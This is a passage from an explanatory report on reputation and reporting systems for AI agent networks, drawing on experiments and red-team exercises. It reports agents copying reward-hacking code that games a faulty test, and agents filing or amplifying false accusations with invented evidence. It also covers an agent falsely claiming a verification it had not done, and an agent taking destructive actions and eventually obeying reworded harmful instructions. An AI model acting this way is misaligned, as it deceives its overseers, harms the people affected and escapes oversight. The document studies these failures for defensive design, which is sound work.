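Under the fixed penalty, reliability levels off at 0.4, and a reporter that files six true reports for each false one can stay at 2/3. Under escalation, no fixed ratio can maintain that level, because the credit for true reports grows in proportion to their number while the penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of false ones. To stay at 2/3 after *f* false reports, an agent needs 3*f*(*f*+1) true ones, or six for one false report and 330 for ten. An attacker filing 300 reports could include 100 false ones and stay at 2/3 under the simple rule, compared with 42 under the fixed penalty and nine under escalation.

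The same arithmetic also lowers the reliability scores of honest reporters. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports because either the agent or the checker made a mistake. The agent's reliability under escalation is about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. An agent that automatically rates every tool call could file that many.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) describes another kind of laundering, in which an agent earns trust at one skill and exploits it at another. When an agent has no record at a skill, the system under attack uses a score derived from its record at other skills, however little evidence that score rests on. In a test that carried trust from a note-taking app to a phone app, one fabricated success did as much damage as 24, so limiting how much evidence an agent can accumulate doesn't help. A reporter might similarly build a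 record on trivial tools and then accuse a payment service. Pulling scores with little evidence towards neutral, as Cairn does, should make this harder.

### How the rules performed

Ye and Steinhardt tested each rule in 12 settings, combining the three competitions with four kinds of bad agent (one finetuned and three prompted). They scored each rule by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of innocent agents it removed. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

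| Rule | Social media, finetuned | Chatbot, finetuned | Fishery, finetuned | Lowest of all 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Remove the false reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weight by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Checking reports before acting on them improved the score in 11 of the 12 settings and made no difference in the other. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 settings, and in eight of the 12 it also needed less checking than the check-first rule.

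Removing false reporters gave the best score in five settings, more than any other rule. In all five, the bad agents' instructions hinted at abusing reports or told them to do so, and agents that constantly file false reports are soon removed. But the rule did worse than chance against finetuned agents in the chatbot setting. It gave habitual liars the same penalty as good agents that made one honest mistake or whose correct report the checker wrongly rejected. The escalating rule avoids this because a failed report only reduces the reporter's influence, but it can be slower to remove bad agents because other agents have to report them first.

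Small differences between the scores mean little. Against finetuned social media agents, the escalating rule scored 2.76 over eight runs in the main test, but 3.40 over four runs with the same settings in a later test of different penalty sizes. The rule's consistency across settings is stronger evidence for escalation than any single score.

The experiment lasted fifteen rounds, which left little time for liars to repair their reputations or for honest agents to accumulate errors, so it hardly tests how these effects add up over the long run. Agents also couldn't return under new names, although the reliability rules give every newcomer enough weight to trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might target the checker, which reads text that the reporter wrote.

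Real agents also don't divide neatly into good and bad, and nobody knows what share of them would lie. An even split is a severe test, since slander overwhelmed the scores at about that point in the simulation by Chard and colleagues. A simpler rule might be enough for a pool with few liars, particularly if reports can be checked.

### Penalties without proof

The checker in these experiments could read what the accused agent had done, but a pool that receives a complaint about a currency server may have no evidence beyond the complaint itself.

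*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where language-model merchants made up product features to win sales. The platform saw only complaints, and satisfied buyers filed some of these by mistake. The paper's rule ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5%, slightly above the expected rate of mistaken complaints, and penalises only the excess. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, 96% under the beta rule, and 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint.

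A similar allowance for reporters could protect honest agents from the slow decline that escalation causes, but it would also let a careful liar hide a few false reports within it. The allowance also assumes that mistaken complaints arrive at a predictable rate, but a group of rivals could deliberately push an honest seller above the limit. Yang and colleagues left colluding merchants to future work.

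The experiment also suggests that a penalty may limit a liar's influence without making it more honest. Lower reputation and lost sales alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. Fabrication fell sharply only when the software responded to a drop in a merchant's score by prompting the merchant to reconsider its recent actions.

### Deposits and rewards

A pool can also make false reports cost money. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten agents that could collude to take work from others. Anyone reporting collusion had to put down a deposit of 1,000, which they lost if the system's manager did not confirm the report. If the manager confirmed it, the reporter got the deposit back, plus a reward paid from the colluders' deposits.

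False reporters ended up with about 6,000 and honest agents with 7,000, and the difference is the lost deposit. This is weak evidence that deposits deter lying, because the researchers decided in advance which agents would lie and assumed an honest manager. They also didn't run a version that removed only the reporting deposit, so they didn't measure how many false reports the deposit prevents.

Their payoff formula shows when such a deposit would fail to deter false reports. Suppose the reward equals one deposit for each agent accused. Accusing one innocent agent then pays on average if the chance that the manager wrongly accepts the report is above 50%, and accusing four at once pays if that chance is above 20%. Both thresholds are lower if the reporter also profits from losing a competitor, as the advertisers did in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment.

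Rewards seem to encourage reporting. When Liu and colleagues removed the reward, the collusion rate among ChatGPT-5.4 agents rose from 53% to 67% at one deposit level. Anonymity also mattered, because agents that feared retaliation were more likely to stay silent. A pool that protects reporters by hiding their names would still need a way to link each reporter's past errors to its later reports.

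Deposits work best when someone can verify the claims they back. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers could stake money on their product claims and lost it if a buyer successfully challenged a claim. This reduced deception compared with ratings alone. But those buyers learned a product's true quality after purchase, while an agent whose tool call timed out may never learn why.

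### Rare audits and loyalty to a group

A penalty also has little effect if the chance of getting caught is small. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a scientific conference where language-model agents reviewed competitors' papers. Each dishonest review had a 1% chance of being audited, and an audit led to a two-round ban on submitting papers, so the average penalty per dishonest review was only 0.02 rounds of submissions.

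The instructions offered reviewers the option of marking down a rival's paper, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would think of it themselves. DeepSeek agents took that option in 12–20% of cases when working alone, and in 75–80% of cases against outsiders when they were in groups of five that shared a goal. When the researchers told group members to care only about their own papers, the rate was still 39%, compared with 12% for agents outside the groups. Qwen agents showed a smaller gap in the same direction. If agents that work for the same company behave like this, they could send a pool several dishonest reports without being told to coordinate.

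### Accusations that agents can ignore

False reports do less damage when agents are free to ignore them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had self-interested agents share public gossip and then decide whom to help. The researchers added two attackers that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticized the rest. With most of the eight models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted the false criticism.

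The results don't show that gossip is safer than formal reporting, because two attackers are a much smaller threat than in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, where half of the population was bad. But the agents could correct a smear only because they were free to keep dealing with its target, and a rule that removes agents on the first report would end that freedom.

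## Experiments on warnings, labels and retractions among AI agents

The damage a false report does depends on how agents respond to it in a shared record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such responses in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote computer programs rather than rating tools, but their shared records contained mistaken approvals, warnings and reversals like those a trust pool might hold.

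### Copying an approved cheat

Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code or reported the faulty test, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

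Agents in teams could open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise, so the faulty test made it accept cheats and reject honest work. In most experiments, Vaid put the first cheat in the file. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models, as the table shows.

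| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, which probably explains the 44% in the first row. That statement alone led 30 of 68 agents working individually to cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model that resists a bad record in one experiment may therefore not do so on other tasks, and other versions of it may not either.

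### Reversing an approval

To test a retraction, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had received a penalty. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment with no labels and no acceptance rule, 64% copied it. The reversal therefore seems to have removed most of the increase in copying that the approval had added, but agents could still see and use the code.

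Rejecting cheats from the start also did not stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated.

The wording of a correction also mattered. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 80% cheated when the record had a header describing it as informational only, compared with 86% without the header. The figure fell to 44% with a note explaining that the test was faulty. The same note had less effect on gpt-5.6-luna agents, 81% of which still cheated. A retraction that explains the original mistake may work better than a general disclaimer, at least with some models.

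Deleting a false statement can work much better than labelling it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) examined agents that scheduled meetings through shared message boards, where adversarial agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had believed the claim, the researchers asked the same agent again. The answers were still false in 58% of cases when the agent could see the full conversation, compared with 2% after the researchers removed the messages that seemed to sustain the belief.

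In a second task, about dividing up work, the same method disrupted good decisions as well as bad ones. Deletion also destroys the history an investigator would need, although a pool could move withdrawn entries to an archive that agents don't read.

### Warnings

Warnings worked well when nobody had approved the cheat. When an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell from 64% to 21%. In another experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when a label marked the cheat as accepted.

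A second warning removed most of the cheating that remained after the first. Of 80 agents that saw one unlabelled cheat and no warning, 61 cheated. With one warning, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents either kept silent or posted warnings. When the honest agents kept silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the cheating did not carry over.

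All these warnings were true, and agents could check them by reading the test. If agents respond the same way to false warnings, two liars could drive most agents away from a harmless tool.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that unanimous peers misled models more than they corrected them. They had four small open models answer questions, showed them the answers of six simulated peers, and let them answer again. When the peers were divided, models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. The gap may be partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. Models also moved towards answers from peers with titles such as "team leader", whether or not those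 answers were right.

Vaid's labels concern a piece of work, not the trustworthiness of an agent or tool, so they are limited evidence about reputation signals. Agents can still copy code from a record after it has been rejected, whereas a withdrawn approval of a tool may give them much less to copy. However, Vaid's agents could inspect the code. Agents reading a reputation score often can't see the evidence behind it, so they might follow the score more closely. The finding most likely to carry over is that a later warning can't be relied on to undo an approval that agents have already seen.

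### From a small error to a false consensus

A group of agents can settle on a mistake through ordinary discussion. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents at first disagreed about whether frightened spiders run towards people for protection. By the third round, all seven agreed that the spiders do.

Xie and colleagues, whose spreading model was described earlier, studied how this happens in teams of agents that build on each other's work. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six widely used agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

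One study estimated that agents drop an error at a rate of 0 to 2.5% per round across four network layouts. With drop rates this low, under its model, an error would spread through a group of ten agents who all read each other even if each exposure had only a 0.3% chance of persuading an agent.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where one agent coordinates the others, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 16% of agents in the first framework and 10% in the second. A shared trust pool resembles the coordinator because every participating agent reads from it, so one agent's mistake may do little harm until the pool publishes it.

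#### Blocking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that intercepts messages between agents and splits them into individual claims. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed, passes on those that follow from the record, and sends back those that contradict it. Depending on the setting, it either checks the remaining claims against outside evidence or forwards them marked as uncertain. The record also stores where each claim came from, so an auditor can trace an error to its source.

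In tests with planted errors, 88% to 93% of tasks ended with a usable result free of the error, depending on how strictly the program checked. The rate was 32% when agents only reviewed their own output. The program used 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per successful task.

Detecting bad claims barely helped unless the program also blocked them. When the researchers switched off blocking, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This fits Vaid's finding that many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. But the program had a knowledge base that the researchers had prepared, and a pool may have nothing similar for an unfamiliar currency converter.

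Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work accumulates. Their measure counts the rounds of contaminated work before a correction. That count would grow with any delay, so it doesn't show that late corrections are less effective.

### Well-meaning agents with false information

False information can spread through a group of agents even when none of them is dishonest. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared the result with a majority vote among three agents that had the same information but did not communicate.

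When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate when the debate ended in a vote. The two well-informed agents could outvote the third if they voted without hearing its arguments. When two or all three agents were misinformed, discussion often improved accuracy, by up to 24 points.

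The misinformed agent changed more of the other agents' answers because it disagreed more often, not because it was more persuasive than other dissenters. Other agents adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Becker and colleagues then tried two defences. In one, they added a sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. In the other, they added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. This never improved accuracy, perhaps because the other agents had already stated their answers.

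The debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so their results overstate the effect of typical misinformation. The comparison with silent voting still favours collecting trust reports before reporters see anyone else's, at least when most of the reports are accurate. Banerjee's argument for keeping the first few choices private supports the same approach.

### Corrections after the source has gone

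False beliefs can last after their source stops promoting them. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent promoted made-up claims to five honest agents. All six could exchange messages, keep private notes, and publish articles that the others could find by searching.

Ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds of discussion, honest agents accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and who could message whom. The two Claude models averaged 35% and 40%, GPT-5.5 averaged 50%, and Qwen3-32B averaged 94.5%. In tests with two of the smaller models, removing the promoter halfway through changed acceptance by less than one percentage point.

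| Response to the false claims | Honest agents accepting them at the end |
|---|---|
| No correction | 84.4% |
| Reminder from the start to judge evidence independently | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim, available through search | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% |

The claims concerned things that don't exist, so agents had no independent evidence against them. An agent that hears about an unfamiliar tool is often in a similar position. The result favours sending retractions directly to everyone who received the original entry over publishing them for agents to find. Even so, more than a quarter of agents kept the false belief. They may have stored it in their notes, where it can outlast a correction, as a saved revocation does.

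### When models share mistakes

Agents can also make the same mistake without hearing it from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

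Having the same developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. Accuracy made a larger difference on the first set, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models did.

Models agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are easy to mistake for right ones. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this across 38 models and still found shared errors. They also measured how differently models write by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. The excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as large for the most different pairs as for the most similar ones.

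Newer models show the same problem when they judge other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked groups of models which of two responses was better and compared their errors. A correlation of 0 means that two judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The researchers convert the average correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

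$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All of these together | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet they shared more of their errors than the three Gemini models did. Errors by strong and small models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average. Combining strong and small models gave the most independent information, but their vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

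A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges. The questions were about how sentences relate to each other, and people disagreed on some of them, so these figures may not hold for checks with clearer answers.

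### Corroboration among agents built on one model

Hossain and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much information agreement among similar agents provides. They found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that were trained from the same model and differed only by random variation in training. At a correlation of 0.38, forty such agents would provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and adding more agents could not raise that above about 2.6. The booking agents would probably provide even less, since they share a time limit as well as a model.

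Correlated errors can make a second flag on a blocklist much weaker evidence. With the checkers from the earlier calculations, a tool with one flag has a 48% chance of being malicious, and a tool with two independent flags has about a 99% chance. If the checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.56, like those of the three strongest judges, two flags would mean only about a 61% chance. That correlation comes from a different task, so the 61% is an illustration, but it shows why operators of a pool that requires two reports should check which models produced them.

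Agents might discount repeated reports if they knew the reports came from the same source, but not all models use this information. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on claims about invented people. Two small models accepted far more false claims when given three reports instead of one, and they ignored a note that the reports shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account.

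Telling agents to count each source only once can also backfire. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and compared the models' estimates with the exact probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their estimates worse when reports from the same source erred independently, because they discarded useful evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse in that case, but improved them when the reports were exact copies.

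A pool would therefore need to give agents verified information about who sent each report and how closely the reports are related. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a statement even when nothing confirms the claim, so a slanderer could make one report look like several by inventing different origins for it.

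## Red-team tests of live agent networks

In a red-team exercise, people attack a system with its operator's permission to find its weaknesses. Two groups ran such exercises in early 2026 on agents that had memories, tools and regular contact with each other. In both, agents spread false accusations but also warned each other about real attacks.

### A false accusation on Microsoft's platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models. They posted in a public forum, sent private messages, traded goods and voted on each other's posts. These votes set each agent's reputation score, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

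In one test, the attacker got an agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some commenters invented evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread a "witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

The accusation had less support than the length of the thread suggested. The agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of the comments, while the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Even so, 42 agents is a large share of the platform, and the attacker had prompted only a few of them.

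In the spreading models described earlier, agents either repeat a claim or drop it, but here they added invented evidence to it. Tracing every report to its first observer would expose copies but not invented details, because the agent that invented a detail appears to be its first observer.

Penalties for false reports would also have fallen on the wrong party. The attacker never posted in the thread, and nothing in it pointed to them. A rule like those Ye and Steinhardt tested would have lowered the standing of the deceived agent, even though its principal had neither written nor approved the accusation.

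### Corroboration from the attacker

Microsoft Research also tested what happens when agents try to verify a claim. The attacker ran three accounts with official-sounding names that told agents about a made-up audit and vouched for each other. Agents that tried to confirm the story ended up asking the attacker, and many then complied. One summarised its private conversations with five other agents, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, but the platform's logs did not support this.

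Some agents refused to treat agreement as proof, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research doesn't report how many agents refused or how many did not, nor which models the refusing agents ran on, so it is unclear whether newer models resisted better.

A pool that requires three reports before it lists a tool would be vulnerable to the same trick. An agent can protect itself somewhat by choosing its own second source instead of one the first reporter suggests. The attacker would then need to control a large share of the possible sources to have a good chance of being asked.

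### Bans and accusations in *Agents of Chaos*

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to manipulate six agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and lasting memory, shared chat servers with people and other agents, and could rewrite their own instructions.

Ash, one of the six agents, was the agent described earlier that emailed an impostor's lie to its whole mailing list. It also agreed to ban the accused person. Ash contacted more than 52 agents, according to the project's index of logs. Several people who received the message asked the researcher about it within minutes.

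Another test used something much closer to a blocklist. The agent Ash had agreed to follow a document of rules controlled by a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher added a table of banned members and their alleged offences, such as violence. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the chat server, including researchers. It also shared the document with another agent without being told to.

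Ash refused about half the time when reminded to follow other harmful instructions in the document. The researcher then reworded them, and Ash eventually complied in every case, so its refusals offered little lasting protection. The test also shows the danger of approving a list once and then following whatever its keeper adds. Mail servers face the same danger when a blocklist's domain name passes to a new owner.

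One questionable listing arose without any researcher planting it. A researcher had asked Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password, and Ash wiped its own local email set-up to do so. After Ash posted about this on Moltbook, an agent from outside the lab put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft. The outside agent had some reason for concern, because Ash had disabled its owner's email software without asking him. But "theft" was wrong, because the researcher who supposedly owned the password had requested the deletion. The label went further than the evidence, as "harasser" did on the Good Game Auto Blocker.

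### Warnings that helped

A researcher asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After a routine reminder from their owner to check their email, both agents posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was testing what access they had. Mira replied that it would stop accepting such requests from the researcher.

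The warning was correct, but its effect may have been brief. The revised web version of *Agents of Chaos* reports that the researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files. A false accusation that an agent writes down may therefore outlast a useful warning that is lost when the conversation ends.

On Microsoft's platform, one agent began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions were only to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The same voting system had helped spread the false accusation, so an agent that trusted popular posts would have accepted both the manifesto and the accusation. Cairn's study of Moltbook likewise found no relation between karma and the judged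 quality of comments.

Microsoft Research concludes that the manifesto made the network more resistant. This is plausible, but nobody ran the same attacks on a similar group of agents that had not seen the manifesto. The agents that refused might have done so anyway, for example because they had already read forum discussions of the attacks. Vaid's experiments, which compared agents with and without a warning, are stronger evidence that warnings change what agents do.

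### Two agents, one piece of evidence

Doug and Mira also showed how agreement can create false confidence. A researcher emailed both agents, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over his chat and email accounts. Both correctly rejected the story, but when challenged, they checked it by asking their owner through the chat account that had supposedly been compromised. They accepted his reply that he was still himself as proof, and one of them described their agreement as "good redundancy".

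An intruder in control of the account would have given the same answer. The reply was therefore about equally likely whether or not the story was true, so it provided almost no evidence either way, no matter how many agents read it. Doug and Mira had better reasons for doubt, such as the email's urgent tone, but their supposed check did not strengthen those reasons.

They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered. If the story had been true, their real owner would have had no way to regain their trust. The owner of a wrongly listed tool is in a similar position when a pool has no appeals process.

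### Spontaneous warnings on Moltbook

Agents also caution each other outside the laboratory. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments on the platform. They found wording typical of instructions, such as "run" or "must", in 18.4% of posts. These posts were more likely than others to draw cautioning replies.

*Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society* (2026), their second paper on the same data, found that a post one standard deviation higher on a count of such wording had about 14% higher odds of receiving a cautioning reply. It is less clear that the replies had any effect. In 32 discussions that could be compared before and after the first caution, later comments contained fewer instructions on average, but the uncertainty range for the average change included zero. There was also no clear change in how cautioned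 agents posted afterwards.

Both papers identify instructions and cautions by matching words, so a harmless recipe can score as high as a dangerous command. Their results are evidence that agents react to instructions, but not that agents can recognise which instructions are harmful.

*MoltNet* (2026) describes agents on Moltbook objecting to automated spam. Sixty communities discussed the spam without having received it, and half of them contained complaints. News of a problem can reach a community before the problem does, which is useful if the complaint is right, but it also means that agents may condemn something they know only from others.

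*When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that human operators typically configure and oversee Moltbook's agents, so some of these warnings may not be spontaneous. They may not be independent either. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation that could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 90 agents per person.

### Could the agents have told the difference?

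The wording of a warning did not reliably show whether it was true. Doug's warning that the researcher was "probing our filesystem access" was true, but it sounds almost the same as the invented accusation on Microsoft's platform. However, Doug had received the request directly and described it in detail, and Mira had received it too and could compare the warning with its own experience.

The agents that joined the pile-on had no such evidence. Each could have searched its own messages from the accused agent or asked the accuser for the suspicious ones. Finding nothing wouldn't have cleared the accused agent, which might have approached only other agents. Settling the matter would have required the platform's records of who had sent what to whom, which no single agent could see. So the agents could have noticed that they had no grounds for the accusation, but they probably couldn't have disproved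 it.

Checking should have been easier in some of the other cases. The false auditors' messages reached one victim within eight seconds of each other, a reason to doubt that the senders were independent. The victim's principal or the platform's operator could probably have said whether an audit existed. Ash could have compared the impostor's account number with its owner's, as it had successfully in an earlier test. The accused person's name was also a clue, since "Haman Harasha" is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther.

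*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) starts from the view that an agent can't judge whether another agent is sincere. These cases suggest that an agent often doesn't need to if it can check the claim. Doug's warning would have been just as useful if Doug had wanted to damage the researcher's reputation. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the harder task is telling independent agreement from coordinated repetition, which an agent can't do by counting messages.

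Confirming who sent a message is also not enough. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) analyses two unplanned incidents. In one, some OpenAI agents used cryptographic signatures to verify whom they were dealing with, but the group still acted on a false belief about how its work would be judged.

The privacy manifesto also had the advantage of warning about a kind of request without accusing anyone. An agent can test such a warning against the next request it receives. If the warning is wrong, agents become too cautious about some harmless requests, but no single agent loses its reputation. A pool could reasonably publish general warnings on weaker evidence than it requires for an entry that names a tool or an agent.

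### How far the results extend

Neither exercise produced failure rates. *Agents of Chaos* aimed to show that certain weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each. The researchers chose the attacks, sometimes revised those that failed, and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. They also gave untrusted people direct access, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran their agents. A more restricted set-up would have prevented some of the attacks.

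Some of the models tested, particularly GPT-4o, were already old. Newer models may be harder to fool, but they can still draw false conclusions about each other without an attacker's help. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave agents incompatible tasks on the same computer system without telling them about each other. The agents concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose. The booking agent made the same kind of mistake when it assumed a slow reply was malicious.

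A more informative test would plant true and false accusations under the same conditions and compare the responses. Neither group did this. The 299 comments show that many agents can support a baseless accusation, but not whether a well-founded one would have won more support. If it wouldn't have, counting how many agents endorse an accusation doesn't help a pool judge whether it is true.

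## What current specifications say about error, expiry and appeal

An agent that can't judge an accusation by its popularity has to examine the record behind it, and the pool's specification largely determines what that record contains. Security companies exchange threat data in a standard format, STIX, often through its companion protocol, TAXII. Many use MISP, an open-source platform, to store and share the data. Agents can use the ERC-8004 registries and the official registry of MCP servers. SAFE, the exchange for incident reports, and AgentReputation, a research design, were still proposals when published in 2026.

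| System and status | Names the first observer? | States confidence? | Expires? | Does a retraction reach everyone? | Notice and appeal for the listed party? | Cost of a false report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIX with TAXII (in use) | Optional | Optional, 0–100 | Optional end date | Only those who fetch again | No | None |
| MISP (in use) | Names the organisation that created the record | Optional tags | Optional decay | Only servers that synchronise again | No | None |
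| ERC-8004 ratings (in use) | Names the reviewer's account | No standard field | No | Only those who look again | Public record and right of reply, no appeal | Same small fee as a true report |
| MCP registry (in use) | Holds no ratings | No | No | Only those who look again | Publisher can dispute a removal | None |
| SAFE (draft) | Confidential reports | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Notice to "affected" organisations | None announced |
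| AgentReputation (untested proposal) | No field for it | Strength of the check | Older evidence counts less | No mechanism described | A field for disputes, no procedure | None for reporters |

### The timeout as a STIX record

In *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), which the standards organisation OASIS published with draft corrections, an indicator contains a pattern for detecting suspicious or malicious activity. Suppose the booking agent turns its timeout into an indicator that matches the currency server's domain name. The record must include an identifier, the times of its creation and latest change, the pattern, and the date from which the pattern is valid. Nearly everything else that would help a receiver judge it is optional, so both of these versions follow the standard.

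| Field | Bare record | Careful record |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Omitted, so anonymous | The travel agency |
| Type | Omitted | Anomalous activity |
| Confidence | Omitted, so unspecified | 30 out of 100 |
| Valid until | Omitted, so no end date | Seven days after the timeout |
| Evidence | None | A linked observation of one connection that ended after fifteen seconds |

#### What a receiver can check

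Anyone who passes the record on unchanged must keep its identifier and creator. An agent that receives it from three pools can therefore see that it has three copies of one report. If all forty booking agents filed their own indicators, the identifiers would differ, but the receiving agent could still group the indicators by creator, provided they named the travel agency. The standard fields don't include the booking agents' time limit or underlying model, so the agency would have to put these in the free-text description.

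The linked observation shows how little evidence there is. However, the receiver can't confirm from the record alone that the travel agency wrote it, because the fields common to STIX records don't include a digital signature. The receiver has to trust the server that delivered the record.

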